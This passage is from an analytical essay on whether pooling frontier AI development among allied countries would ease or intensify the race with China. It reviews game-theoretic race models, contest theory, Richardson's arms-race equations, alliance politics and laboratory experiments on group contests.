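Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, between 0 and some maximum, and calculate the average risk of disaster for different numbers of teams rather than for particular mergers like these. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, and the lower the risk.

When every team knows all the capabilities, and the maximum is no higher than enmity, the average risk is:

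1 − maximum capability ÷ (enmity × (number of teams + 1))

The average lead shrinks as more teams join, because the top two are likely to be closer together. When enmity and maximum capability are both 1, the risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with three.

The paper also has formulas for lower enmity and for teams that know less. With a maximum capability of 1, they give these risks of disaster, in per cent:

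| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33 | 63 | 53 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

Removing a team helps in every case here, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Halving enmity among three teams helps even more than removing one of them. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects, building trust and sharing discoveries as ways to reduce enmity. They don't consider that a joint project might raise the enmity of those left out.

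Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

These calculations compare races with different numbers of teams, which is a little different from merging existing teams. In them, a merged team gets one random capability like any other team, so it gains nothing from having two teams' people and chips.

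Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, every competitor ends up with a working technology, and the least careful one determines the risk for everybody. Competitors gain ground by loosening their restrictions. They all end up equally reckless, and how reckless they become depends only on the competitor that most wants to win.

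The risk of catastrophe is then highest with two competitors, as long as neither values winning more than it fears catastrophe. Becoming slightly more reckless improves a competitor's chance of winning more when it has one rival than when it has four. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and small advantages are highly decisive, Polborn's formula gives a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 39 per cent with three and 32 per cent with five. A single developer would have no reason to take the risk.

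On this view, merging the Western developers into one project facing one Chinese project would be slightly worse than leaving three competitors, while a global project would be far better than either. But Polborn assumes that all competitors are equally capable until they choose how reckless to be, so the merged project gains no lead, which is the main benefit that supporters of pooling expect. His result is best read as a warning about mergers that leave two evenly matched sides.

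In a later model, more competitors do increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

They also find that firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

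More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety changes at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer, because they spend some of those resources on precautions. This suggests that pooling should reduce the number of competitors before adding compute. Belfield's plan reverses that order, starting with a large pilot project and absorbing the private companies later.

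The model still gives some support to Belfield's pilot, because a government project that put safety ahead of speed could make private competitors more cautious. But the pilot probably would not be such a project, since Belfield wants it to produce a leading model. The competitors in the paper are firms in one industry, so it is mainly evidence about the internal race.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release too early in order to get in first, or to hold back too long and let others discover the dangers. Releasing too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, which could be a problem for allies who share methods but keep selling rival products. The paper compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits, so it too has no outside bloc.

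### How much of the racing comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each cause contributes to racing. The model covers the period after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it outperforms top human experts in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of them all.

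In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories put half their compute into capability research. The period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a single rule set that share for all three at the level best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

The difference comes from how much safety a laboratory demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the danger added up over the whole period. A racing laboratory will accept another month only if the reduction is at least:

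number of labs × monthly discount rate + head-start effect × (number of labs − 1) × prize share

Under a common rule, the threshold depends only on the discount rate and is 0.25 per cent a month. A racing laboratory ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two, so it counts only a third of the total, which triples the threshold to 0.75 per cent. The contest for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 percentage points, because a head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning. The total is about 8.3 per cent.

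The risk has two causes, the contest between laboratories and their failure to count all the danger they create, and each makes the other worse. The contest's share of the risk therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the laboratories first count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction.

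The numbers also depend on assumptions nobody has measured. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the head-start effect so that three laboratories will race at the assumed speed. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, and on average the contest accounts for less than half of the gap.

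With two laboratories instead of three, the period lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, it lasts under 15 months and the chance is 81 per cent. This comparison may overstate the benefit of merging, because each laboratory in the model has its own fixed supply of compute. Going from three laboratories to two therefore removes one laboratory's chips, which a real merger would keep. Doubling research compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast in Gan's model, so the merged laboratory could cancel some of the benefit by moving faster.

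The model also has no foreign competitor. If American laboratories stretched an 18-month period to 69 months while Chinese developers, about three months behind, kept their current pace, the Americans would soon lose the lead.

One of Gan's other results concerns shared safety standards, a shallower form of pooling. If every laboratory has to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety research instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories offset part of the benefit by also putting more into capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six American companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed.

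The other result is that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Allied laboratories might get a similar effect without merging if they shared everything with one another, but they would have to share very quickly and keep the findings from China. Gan does not consider how findings might reach China.

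One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a binding common rule. When it adopts the rule's research share, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the rule's benefit. UChicago Harris describes a similar response in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a firm that convincingly commits to caution makes its competitors slow down too.

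### When two rivals can hold back

The external race has fewer players, and they can hardly merge. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this race as two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. In their model, one of the two is certain to build AGI first, and if either accelerates, both face extra risk.

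If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to some lower number, x. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore pays if:

(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > cost of the extra risk

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and x is 0.2. The left side is then 1.8. If the risk lowers a country's payoff by less than 1.8, both countries accelerate whatever the other does, even if both would be better off holding back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk lowers it by more than 1.8, they can both hold back, and neither has a reason to accelerate alone. But they can also get stuck racing, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does better by accelerating too.

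Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and chances, so the model can't represent an alliance pulling ahead. Extending it suggests that a country's temptation to accelerate depends on how much doing so would change its chance of coming first. If the allies' lead were so large that neither side could change the result by hurrying, neither would be tempted to, but a smaller lead might leave the rival with much to gain from hurrying. Pooling could also raise the value of coming first, for example if the allies planned to use their superiority to pressure the loser.

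A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a game where mutual cooperation brings the most growth but both end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries. Allies have no role in this game either.

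*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background, at a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

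The outcome depends on how dangerous a flat-out race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh sum up in a single number, the effective hazard. They compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (own effect − rival's effect)

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × own effect

The own effect is how fast a firm's profits grow as its own capability rises, and the rival's effect is how fast they shrink as the other firm's capability rises. If the own effect is 2, the rival's effect is 1, and safety research runs at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms that start level can't sustain a safe pace. Above 1, they can, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between the cutoffs, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable, and a firm can't bring about the better outcome by slowing down alone, because the outcome also depends on how the other firm responds.

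Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety research went from half to three-quarters of full speed in this example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would stop being stable at a constant hazard of 0.6. This supports pooling safety research, even if no one gains a longer lead. But both firms use the same safety research in this model, so an alliance would have to let China use its results to get this benefit.

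A longer lead may even make cooperation less likely. In the cooperative outcome, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a follower who slows down makes waiting less attractive to the leader. An alliance that had used pooling to get far ahead could be equally reluctant to wait. A long lead doesn't cause this problem in Armstrong's model, because the leader can be careful and still win.

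The two models also differ on hostility. In Armstrong's, higher enmity always reduces safety, at least up to the limit of 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's, if the hazard is constant and the firms can see each other's progress, a stronger effect from the rival makes pacing easier to sustain. Racing side by side then brings each firm little extra profit, so each has less to lose by stopping. This result depends on each firm being able to respond before the other builds a lead.

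### What competitors can see

Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that can hide their newest models for a while. A firm that secretly speeds up gets a head start before its rival notices. If firms doing safety research advance at half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, the head start is worth three months of full-speed work. The length of this delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where firms can hold back only if it is short enough. With any delay, they hold back if racing is very dangerous and race if it is not dangerous enough.

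Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since their teams are safest when they know nothing. This is because their teams choose a safety level once and can't react to what the others do. The leader can use information to see how close the runner-up is, but no team can use it to catch a competitor breaking an agreement. Even in that model, full information is sometimes safer than partial information, because a team that can see it is far ahead has less reason to skimp on safety. With an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 56 per cent risk, compared with 42 per cent if they also know each other's.

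Emery-Xu, Park and Trager published an article on international technology races in 2024. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a study of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Abraham and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing what competitors know can promote cooperation. The article examines what the racers know about one another and does not cover alliances between them.

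A joint project would probably let the allies learn much more about one another's work, which should make it easier for them to hold back together. But with the tight security that Belfield and others want, China would probably take longer to notice a change of pace, unless both sides trusted inspectors to report it.

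## Models of contests between alliances

Contest theory, a branch of economics, includes models in which allies keep their own interests. It covers only how much each competitor spends trying to win, and leaves out the danger of cutting corners on safety. In the basic model, a player with no competitors could win by spending next to nothing, so all the spending comes from racing pressure. Real AI companies would spend a lot even without competitors, because they have products to sell.

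The standard model is the Tullock contest, in which each player chooses how much effort to make. As in a raffle, its chance of winning equals its share of the total. As Corchón explains in *The theory of contests*, economists have derived the same rule from some models of patent races and innovation tournaments, which is a reason to try it on AI.

### What merging does to effort

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs 1. If a player's effort is x and the total is X, its expected profit is x/X − x. It keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the player's expected winnings, which happens when:

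(X − x) ÷ X² = 1

With three equal players, X is 3x, so the condition becomes 2x ÷ 9x² = 1 and each player spends 2/9. Total spending is 2/3, and each player has an expected profit of 1/9.

If A and B merge into one player against C, X is 2x, the condition becomes x ÷ 4x² = 1, and each side puts in 1/4. Total effort falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because A and B no longer compete with each other. But C's effort rises from 2/9 to 1/4, because C now has an even chance of winning and extra effort is worth most in a close contest.

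The merger benefits C more than the partners. Their joint profit rises only from 2/9 to 1/4, while C's more than doubles, from 1/9 to 1/4. With four equal players, a merger between two of them would reduce their joint profit from 1/8 to 1/9. *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) also finds that whether a merger is profitable depends on the number of contestants. AI companies might therefore resist a merger even if it would ease the race.

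So far the merged player is no more efficient than A or B was. If pooling ends duplication, the alliance gets more effort for its money. C may also come to value the prize differently. If a unit of effort costs the alliance c, and the prize is worth v to C, the two sides' conditions are:

C's effort ÷ X² = c

alliance's effort ÷ X² = 1/v

Adding them together gives:

total effort = 1 ÷ (c + 1/v)

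C's effort = c × (total effort)²

If merging halves the alliance's cost per unit of effort and C still values the prize at 1, total effort is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 2/3, and C's effort is 2/9. Both are the same as before the merger, so the race is just as intense. The alliance makes the same effort as A and B combined did before, at half the cost.

Halving the cost is a strong assumption, since it requires that B had been duplicating everything A did. If the savings are smaller, C works harder than it did before the merger, because the contest is closer. C reduces its effort only if the savings are larger. With a cost of 1/4, for example, its effort drops to 0.16.

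These results assume that the merger doesn't frighten C. Suppose it does, and C now values winning at 2 instead of 1. Even if the alliance's costs have halved, total effort rises to 1, which is 50 per cent more than before the merger, and C's own effort more than doubles to 1/2. The alliance's chance of winning falls back to 50 per cent, the same as if the merger had neither cut costs nor frightened C.

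An allied project could well make China value winning the AI race more. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could undermine the nuclear deterrence that keeps the great powers from attacking one another. It cites Chinese strategists' idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. If Beijing believed that an allied project would end American vulnerability, it would have much more at stake than a share of the AI market.

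### Why allies may not act as one player

In a real alliance, several governments usually decide separately how much to contribute. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argue that such alliances spend too little overall and that the larger members pay more than their share. Both happen because every ally benefits from joint defence, whoever pays for it.

Suppose a secure data centre costs 8 units. The first is worth 10 to the United States and 2 to each of four allies, so the United States builds it alone and the allies benefit for free. A second is worth 6 to the United States and 1 to each ally. Its total value of 10 exceeds its cost, but no government will pay 8 for it alone. The pattern resembles NATO in 1964, when the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Denmark spent 3.3 per cent, according to the lecture slides *International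 Alliances*.

Free-riding weakens an alliance in a contest, and what happens to the prize after a win also matters. In the theoretical part of *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) analyse two allies who choose their efforts separately and split the prize equally if they beat their rival, C. Each ally gets only half the prize, whichever of them did the work. If the prize is worth 1 and X is the total effort of all three, each ally's best choice satisfies ½ × C's effort ÷ X² = 1, while C's satisfies allies' effort ÷ X² = 1. C therefore exerts twice as much effort as the two allies combined, 2/9 compared with 1/9.

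If the allies can't agree on a split, they have to fight a second contest over the prize. Each would spend 1/4 on that fight for an even chance at a prize worth 1, so victory over C is worth only 1/4 to each of them. Their joint effort against C falls to 1/25, and an effort of only 4/25 gives C an 80 per cent chance of winning. This is the hold-up problem, in which allies hold back now because they expect to lose much of the gain to one another later.

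A third option is for the allies to divide the prize in proportion to what each put in. Bloch (2010) points out in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* that the contest is then identical to one in which the alliance never formed. This table compares the cases, leaving out any later fight between the allies.

| Arrangement | A and B's joint effort | C's effort | Total | Chance that A or B wins |
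|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate players | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A and B merge, no savings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A and B merge, costs halve | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A and B merge, costs halve, C values the prize at 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Allies share by contribution | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Allies share equally | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Allies fight over the prize afterwards | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 20% |

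The loosest alliances put the least effort into the race. Garfinkel (2002), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, likewise finds that free-riding makes alliances reduce the severity of a conflict. But the loosest alliances ease the race by losing it, which doesn't help anyone who wants the allies to pull ahead and use their lead to be more cautious.

The contest with C also intensifies when the allies settle their own dispute over the prize. If allies who expected to fight over it sign a treaty to share it equally, their effort against C nearly triples and C's rises from 0.16 to 0.22. MacAskill's fixed equity shares would work somewhat like such a treaty. The F-35 programme's paid levels of access are closer to sharing by contribution, which produces four times as much allied effort against C as equal sharing does. According to Bloch, when two alliances of equal size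 choose their own sharing rules, both tie rewards to contributions, though both would be better off with equal shares.

The table also assumes that A gets nothing if B wins alone, which is an enmity of 1. If A and B are instead such close friends that each is equally happy for the other to win, which is an enmity of 0, they free-ride on each other and total effort before a merger is only 1/2. A merged project would value the prize at 2 because it counts the benefit to both countries, which would raise total effort to 2/3. Merging lowers total effort if the enmity between A and B is above about 0.59 and raises it if it is below. Merging hostile allies also looks better than merging friendly ones in the models of safety-cutting, though for a different reason.

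*Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2002) models three players, two of whom can ally against the third and then fight each other. It assumes that each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, and it solves part of the problem numerically. In the model, no two players both want to ally, and the outsider always gains if they do. With three equal players, an alliance lowers each partner's expected payoff from 0.22 to 0.15 and raises the outsider's from 0.22 to about 0.41. One of the paper's examples is two firms that pool their research to win a patent race and then compete to sell the product. Allied AI companies would do roughly the same after a joint project.

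The result depends on the partners being unable to promise how much effort they will make or how they will share the prize. Esteban and Sákovics mention their earlier work, in which partners can share efficiently and alliances may then form against a much weaker third party. Konrad's survey, *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, covers other factors that may matter, including limited budgets, information passed between allies, and favouritism towards one's own group.

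Limited budgets matter especially to middle powers, which can't simply buy more chips. Bloch describes a model by Konrad and Kovenock in which each player has a fixed budget and the biggest spender always wins. If a strong player has a budget of 0.4 and two weak ones have 0.25 each, the weak players expect to gain nothing on their own. If they pool their budgets, they can outspend the strong player. Each weak player then expects a profit of 0.05, and the strong player's expected profit falls from 0.15 to zero. In this model, a coalition of middle powers would become a serious competitor once its combined budget exceeded the leader's, which is still a long way off in AI.

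Allies can also help each other without merging. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026), two players fight separate contests against a common adversary. One player can give the other part of its budget or hand over a contest. Both kinds of transfer can raise the pair's joint payoff under the same conditions and by the same maximum amount. If that holds for AI, lending an ally chips and handing it a line of work could be equally useful to the pair, although the benefits might go to different members.

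A leader might instead try to overcome free-riding by changing what its allies believe. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) models a coordinator who chooses what to tell subordinates about the value of the prize. In the equal-sharing case above, convincing both allies that the prize was twice as large would raise their joint effort from 1/9 to 1/4, as much as a merger would. Officials running an allied project may therefore have a reason to exaggerate the stakes of the AI race. If China also believed the exaggeration, its effort would rise too.

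### Richardson's equations

The Tullock contest compares conditions before and after a merger but leaves out how the two sides react to each other over time. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to describe such reactions while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. According to R. P. Smith, Richardson cited Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when it entered the war, who thought that if one side armed, the other must arm too.

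Richardson's model has two equations. If x is the alliance's stock of arms and y is the rival's:

change in x = k × y − a × x + g

change in y = m × x − b × y + h

The numbers k and m measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The terms g and h represent grievances that would make each side arm even against an unarmed opponent. For AI, x and y could be the compute that each side devotes to frontier training.

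Suppose the alliance adds one unit. The rival eventually responds with m/b units, and the alliance answers those with k/a for each one. After a full round, one unit has led to (k × m) ÷ (a × b) more. If that is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and the race settles down. The condition for stability is therefore:

a × b > k × m

To see what pooling does, give the alliance two members who each react to the rival with strength k and to each other with strength j. Adding their equations together gives a combined reaction to the rival of 2k, while their rivalry cancels part of the restraint that comes from cost. The condition becomes:

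(a − j) × b > 2 × k × m

With a and b at 1, k and m at 0.6, and j at 0.4, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.72, so the race accelerates without limit. If the allies stop reacting to each other, the left side rises to 1 and the race becomes stable. If they also make one joint response to the rival, instead of each matching it separately, the right side falls to 0.36.

The more deeply the allies coordinate, the more the rival would have to overreact to undo this. If the allies have ended their own rivalry but still respond separately to the rival, the race becomes unstable again once m exceeds 0.83. If they plan their response together, m has to exceed 1.67.

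Even a stable race can settle at a higher level if the alliance's formation adds to the rival's grievance. When the allies respond jointly and both sides' grievances are 1, each side ends up with 2.5 units. If the rival's grievance doubles, the rival ends up with 4.1 units and the alliance with 3.4.

These equations apply only if each side is reacting to the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports an argument by Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, that AI competition resembles an ordinary security dilemma more than an arms race, because military spending on AI falls well short of the abnormal growth that marks a true arms race and AI is too general a technology to count like warships. The paper also distinguishes a reciprocal race from two countries modernising in parallel. If Chinese companies are buying chips mainly to serve customers, m is small, and pooling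 will do little to provoke or calm them.

### When a build-up threatens and when it deters

A rival in Richardson's arms race model always increases its effort when its opponent does, whereas the outsider in a Tullock contest reduces its effort if it falls far enough behind. Political scientists have a similar disagreement. In the spiral model, states that want only security frighten one another into competing. In the deterrence model, a state that wants to expand holds back when its opponents look strong and advances when they look weak.

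*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives two conditions that make a spiral more likely. One is that attacking is easier than defending, so whoever moves first gains a lot. The other, which Kreps stresses for AI, is that defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. Even peaceful states have good reason to fear each other when both conditions hold. If neither holds, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and its neighbours can see that it is only defending itself.

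A joint testing centre that publishes its methods does well on both counts, while a secret allied training programme does badly because outsiders can't tell what it is for. AI may also reward moving first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes feedback loops in AI progress that could quickly change the balance of power, and warns that governments might rush to start one or take drastic steps to stop a competitor from starting one. If that is right, a lead of a few months could frighten a rival that would tolerate the same lead in an ordinary industry.

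Jervis also uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that states cooperate more readily when they have less to lose from being cheated. With a longer lead, the alliance can slow down, lose a few months if China secretly doesn't, and still be ahead. But the same lead makes China more vulnerable, because the alliance could break an agreement and win before China caught up. Pooling might therefore make the alliance more willing to sign an agreement and China less willing, unless it includes inspections or limits that protect the weaker side.

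The effect of pooling also depends on the rival's motives. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), uses the security dilemma to explain how states with fundamentally compatible goals can fall into a spiral of competition without anyone making a mistake. If the Chinese government mainly wants to be safe, allied superiority gives it a reason to speed up, and reassurance should work better. But if it wants to dominate, reassurance may only help it catch up. The allies don't know which it wants, and Chinese leaders may disagree among themselves.

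The contest formula suggests that a modest rise in the value C places on winning can offset the discouraging effect of the merger. If pooling cuts the alliance's costs to a quarter and C values the prize as before, C's effort falls from 0.22 to 0.16. A 23 per cent rise in that value returns its effort to 0.22. If the value doubles, C's effort is twice what it was before the merger, despite the alliance's cost advantage.

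Deterrence tends to work better in models of military alliances, but those models are about attacks. In the ones that Bloch surveys, a challenger holds back because the alliance makes an ally more likely to join the fight. Alliances are expensive to maintain, so forming one can show that an ally is serious, and breaking its word would damage its reputation. A training run on Chinese soil is much harder to deter than an invasion. The allies could threaten to cut off trade, as MacAskill proposes, but a country that already lacks their best chips has less to lose.

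### How allies restrain or embolden a leader

Pooling also creates a dilemma among the allies, which Snyder (1984) describes in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. An ally that gives its partners too little support risks abandonment, meaning that they will fail to help when it needs them, while one that gives too much risks entrapment, or being dragged into a conflict over its partners' interests.

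Suppose the United States wants to skip three months of testing to stay ahead of China, and it needs an ally's chipmaking machines to do so. The ally thinks skipping the tests adds a 4 per cent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100, so supplying the machines has an expected loss of 4. Refusing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing American military protection, which the ally values at 60, for an expected loss of 6, so it supplies the machines. If it were surer of American protection and put the chance of losing it at 5 per cent, the expected loss from refusing would be only 3, and it would insist on the tests.

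Allies are therefore better able to restrain a leader when they don't depend on it in other areas, or when the leader has firmly separated its defence promises from its AI policy. The East Asian allies that make the chips may have the most power to slow an American project, but they may also be the least free to use that power because they rely on American protection.

However, firm promises can lead to entrapment, which Bloch describes as a kind of moral hazard in which an alliance emboldens a member to take risks that could harm its partners. An ally sure of American backing might provoke China over chips or Taiwan, knowing that others would share the consequences. The United States could also become bolder if its allies supplied money and equipment for a risky project but had no say over its pace.

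Snyder connects this dilemma to the dilemma between the alliance and its rival. Being firm with the rival reassures allies who fear abandonment, but it worries those who fear entrapment and may start a spiral of hostility. Conciliation has the opposite effects. If Washington offered Beijing a joint pause in frontier training, Tokyo or Taipei might suspect that it was trading away their security. An alliance that has made promises to its most anxious members can find it harder to slow down than a single country would.

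He thinks the dilemma is weaker, and constrains policy towards the rival less, when there are only two great powers. Allies then have nowhere else to go, and the leader can't easily do without them, so neither fears abandonment very much. Frontier AI has two leading countries, which suggests that America's partners could complain about its AI policy with little risk and little effect. That would change if the United States were willing to do without them, or if the middle powers could build their own competitive project.

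Allies' beliefs about the technology may determine whether they follow a reckless partner or free-ride. In *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (Jack Snyder, a different political scientist) argue that in a world of several great powers, states tie themselves tightly to their allies when they think attackers have the advantage, because they can't risk a partner's quick defeat. One reckless ally can then pull the rest into war. When states think defenders have the advantage, they leave others to resist an aggressor. By analogy, allies who believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world may follow the United States in rushing to build it, whatever they think of the risks. Those who expect the lead to matter less are more likely to free-ride.

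An ally that sees entrapment coming can also leave. Writing about defence treaties, Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break its promise to defend an ally if it reasonably expects that ally to entrap it soon and cannot reduce that risk. In a joint AI project, the threat to leave is strongest before a training run, when the leader still needs its partners' chips and money. A right to leave therefore restrains the project only if the partners learn of its plans early enough to use that right.

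## Laboratory experiments and role-play exercises

The contest models assume that players calculate well and care only about money. Economists have tested these models by paying people, mostly students, to compete with tokens that convert into cash. The stakes are small and safety is not a factor, so these experiments are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

### Whether allies free-ride

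In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) had 231 people each play 30 rounds of a three-player Tullock contest. Players A, B and C each chose how many tokens to spend competing for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10.

In half of the rounds, a computer decided whether A and B were allies. In the other half, A and B voted on it, and the computer settled disagreements at random. Allies split the prize equally if they beat C. The table gives the average number of tokens A and B each spent after some practice.

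| Situation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, computer's decision | 100 | 136 |
| Alone, after a vote | 100 | 156 |
| Allied, computer's decision | 25 | 52 |
| Allied, after a vote | 25 | 63 |

Allies spent at least twice as much as the theory predicts, but far less than they did alone. When the computer made the decision, an alliance cut A and B's joint spending by 62 per cent, from 272 tokens to 104. The theory predicted a cut of 75 per cent.

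About half of the votes were for an alliance when players had to pay a small fee to ally, compared with 63 per cent when they had to pay it to stand alone. Players who spent heavily when alone were less likely to want an ally, with good reason: players who voted against an alliance but ended up in one spent 87 tokens on average, while their partners who had wanted it spent 50.

The United States is in a similar position, since it would bring the most to an allied AI project and has the best chance of winning without one. That may be why Belfield and MacAskill both give it most of the control. An equal partnership would suit the allies better but give Washington less reason to join.

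Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reviews many experiments of this kind and finds the same overspending in almost all of them, in some cases up to five times the predicted amount. People also overspend when they compete alone, by a median of 72 per cent across 30 experiments. People may overspend because they enjoy winning, make mistakes, or feel loyal to their group. National pride could similarly increase spending on AI, though finance departments in governments and companies may limit it.

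Larger groups usually win contests, even when theory predicts that free-riding will put them at a disadvantage. In an experiment by Kugler and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, three people competed against five for a prize that the winners split equally. The theory predicted that each member of the smaller group would contribute 7.8 and each member of the larger group 2.8, making the smaller group the favourite, but the larger group won more often. An alliance of many small contributors may therefore be a stronger competitor than contest models predict.

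How much allies free-ride also depends on how their contributions combine. When the result is the sum of everyone's effort, as when allies pay into a shared data centre, some members hold back. When only the best effort counts, roughly as in a research breakthrough, the strong members contribute the most. When the worst effort determines the result, as in protecting a shared model from a thief who needs only one badly guarded copy, free-riding almost disappears. Allies may therefore contribute more reliably to security than to shared funding.

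### How the outsider reacts

C spent about 13 tokens more against alliances formed after a vote than against those the computer imposed. This cancelled the benefit of the allies' extra effort. The allies won 48 per cent of the time after a vote and 47 per cent when the computer decided, but they earned less after a vote because everyone spent more. The evidence for C's reaction is mixed. Herbst and colleagues' regressions show it clearly, but a simpler test comparing whole groups of participants finds no significant difference.

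C also knew how A and B had voted, and spent about 14 fewer tokens when both had voted for the alliance than when only one had. This was sensible because reluctant allies spent the most. A rival government could likewise pay more attention to how badly an alliance's strongest member wants to win than to how united the alliance looks.

Those figures compare two kinds of alliance, whereas *Fight Alone or Together?* (Ke, 2013) compares competing in an alliance with competing alone. Its 216 participants each played 24 rounds. Allies either divided the prize in proportion to what each had spent or held a lottery for it with odds in the same proportion. Neither rule changes anyone's incentives, so the theory predicts that every player will spend 100 tokens with or without an alliance.

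In practice, the player left alone often gave up or spent much less. Ke suggests that people feel at a disadvantage when others are in a group and they are not. If one ally was going to take the whole prize, the allies spent about as much as they would have alone, but if they were going to share it, they spent significantly less. When two pairs faced each other, players spent as much as they did in a contest between four individuals.

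This is the most encouraging laboratory result for supporters of pooling, because the alliance made both sides compete less. It may not apply well to China. A student who feels outnumbered can stop spending and lose nothing more, but a government that expects its rival to gain military superiority may not feel able to stop. China could also pool its own developers, which would make the contest more like one between two pairs.

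The players in these experiments still made their own spending decisions after allying. A joint project would have one budget, which makes it more like the teams Sheremeta and Zhang studied in 2010. According to Ke, those teams discussed the decision, chose a single amount, and spent less than individuals did. Sheremeta and Zhang attributed this to groups being more cautious about risk. If officials behave like the students, a merger could reduce racing for a reason the contest models leave out.

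### Fights over the prize

Allies may also hold back because they expect to fight each other later. Ke and colleagues tested this by making some victorious allies compete for the prize while others split it equally. They report that allies who expected a fight put less effort into beating their shared opponent. Former allies then competed harder against each other than strangers did.

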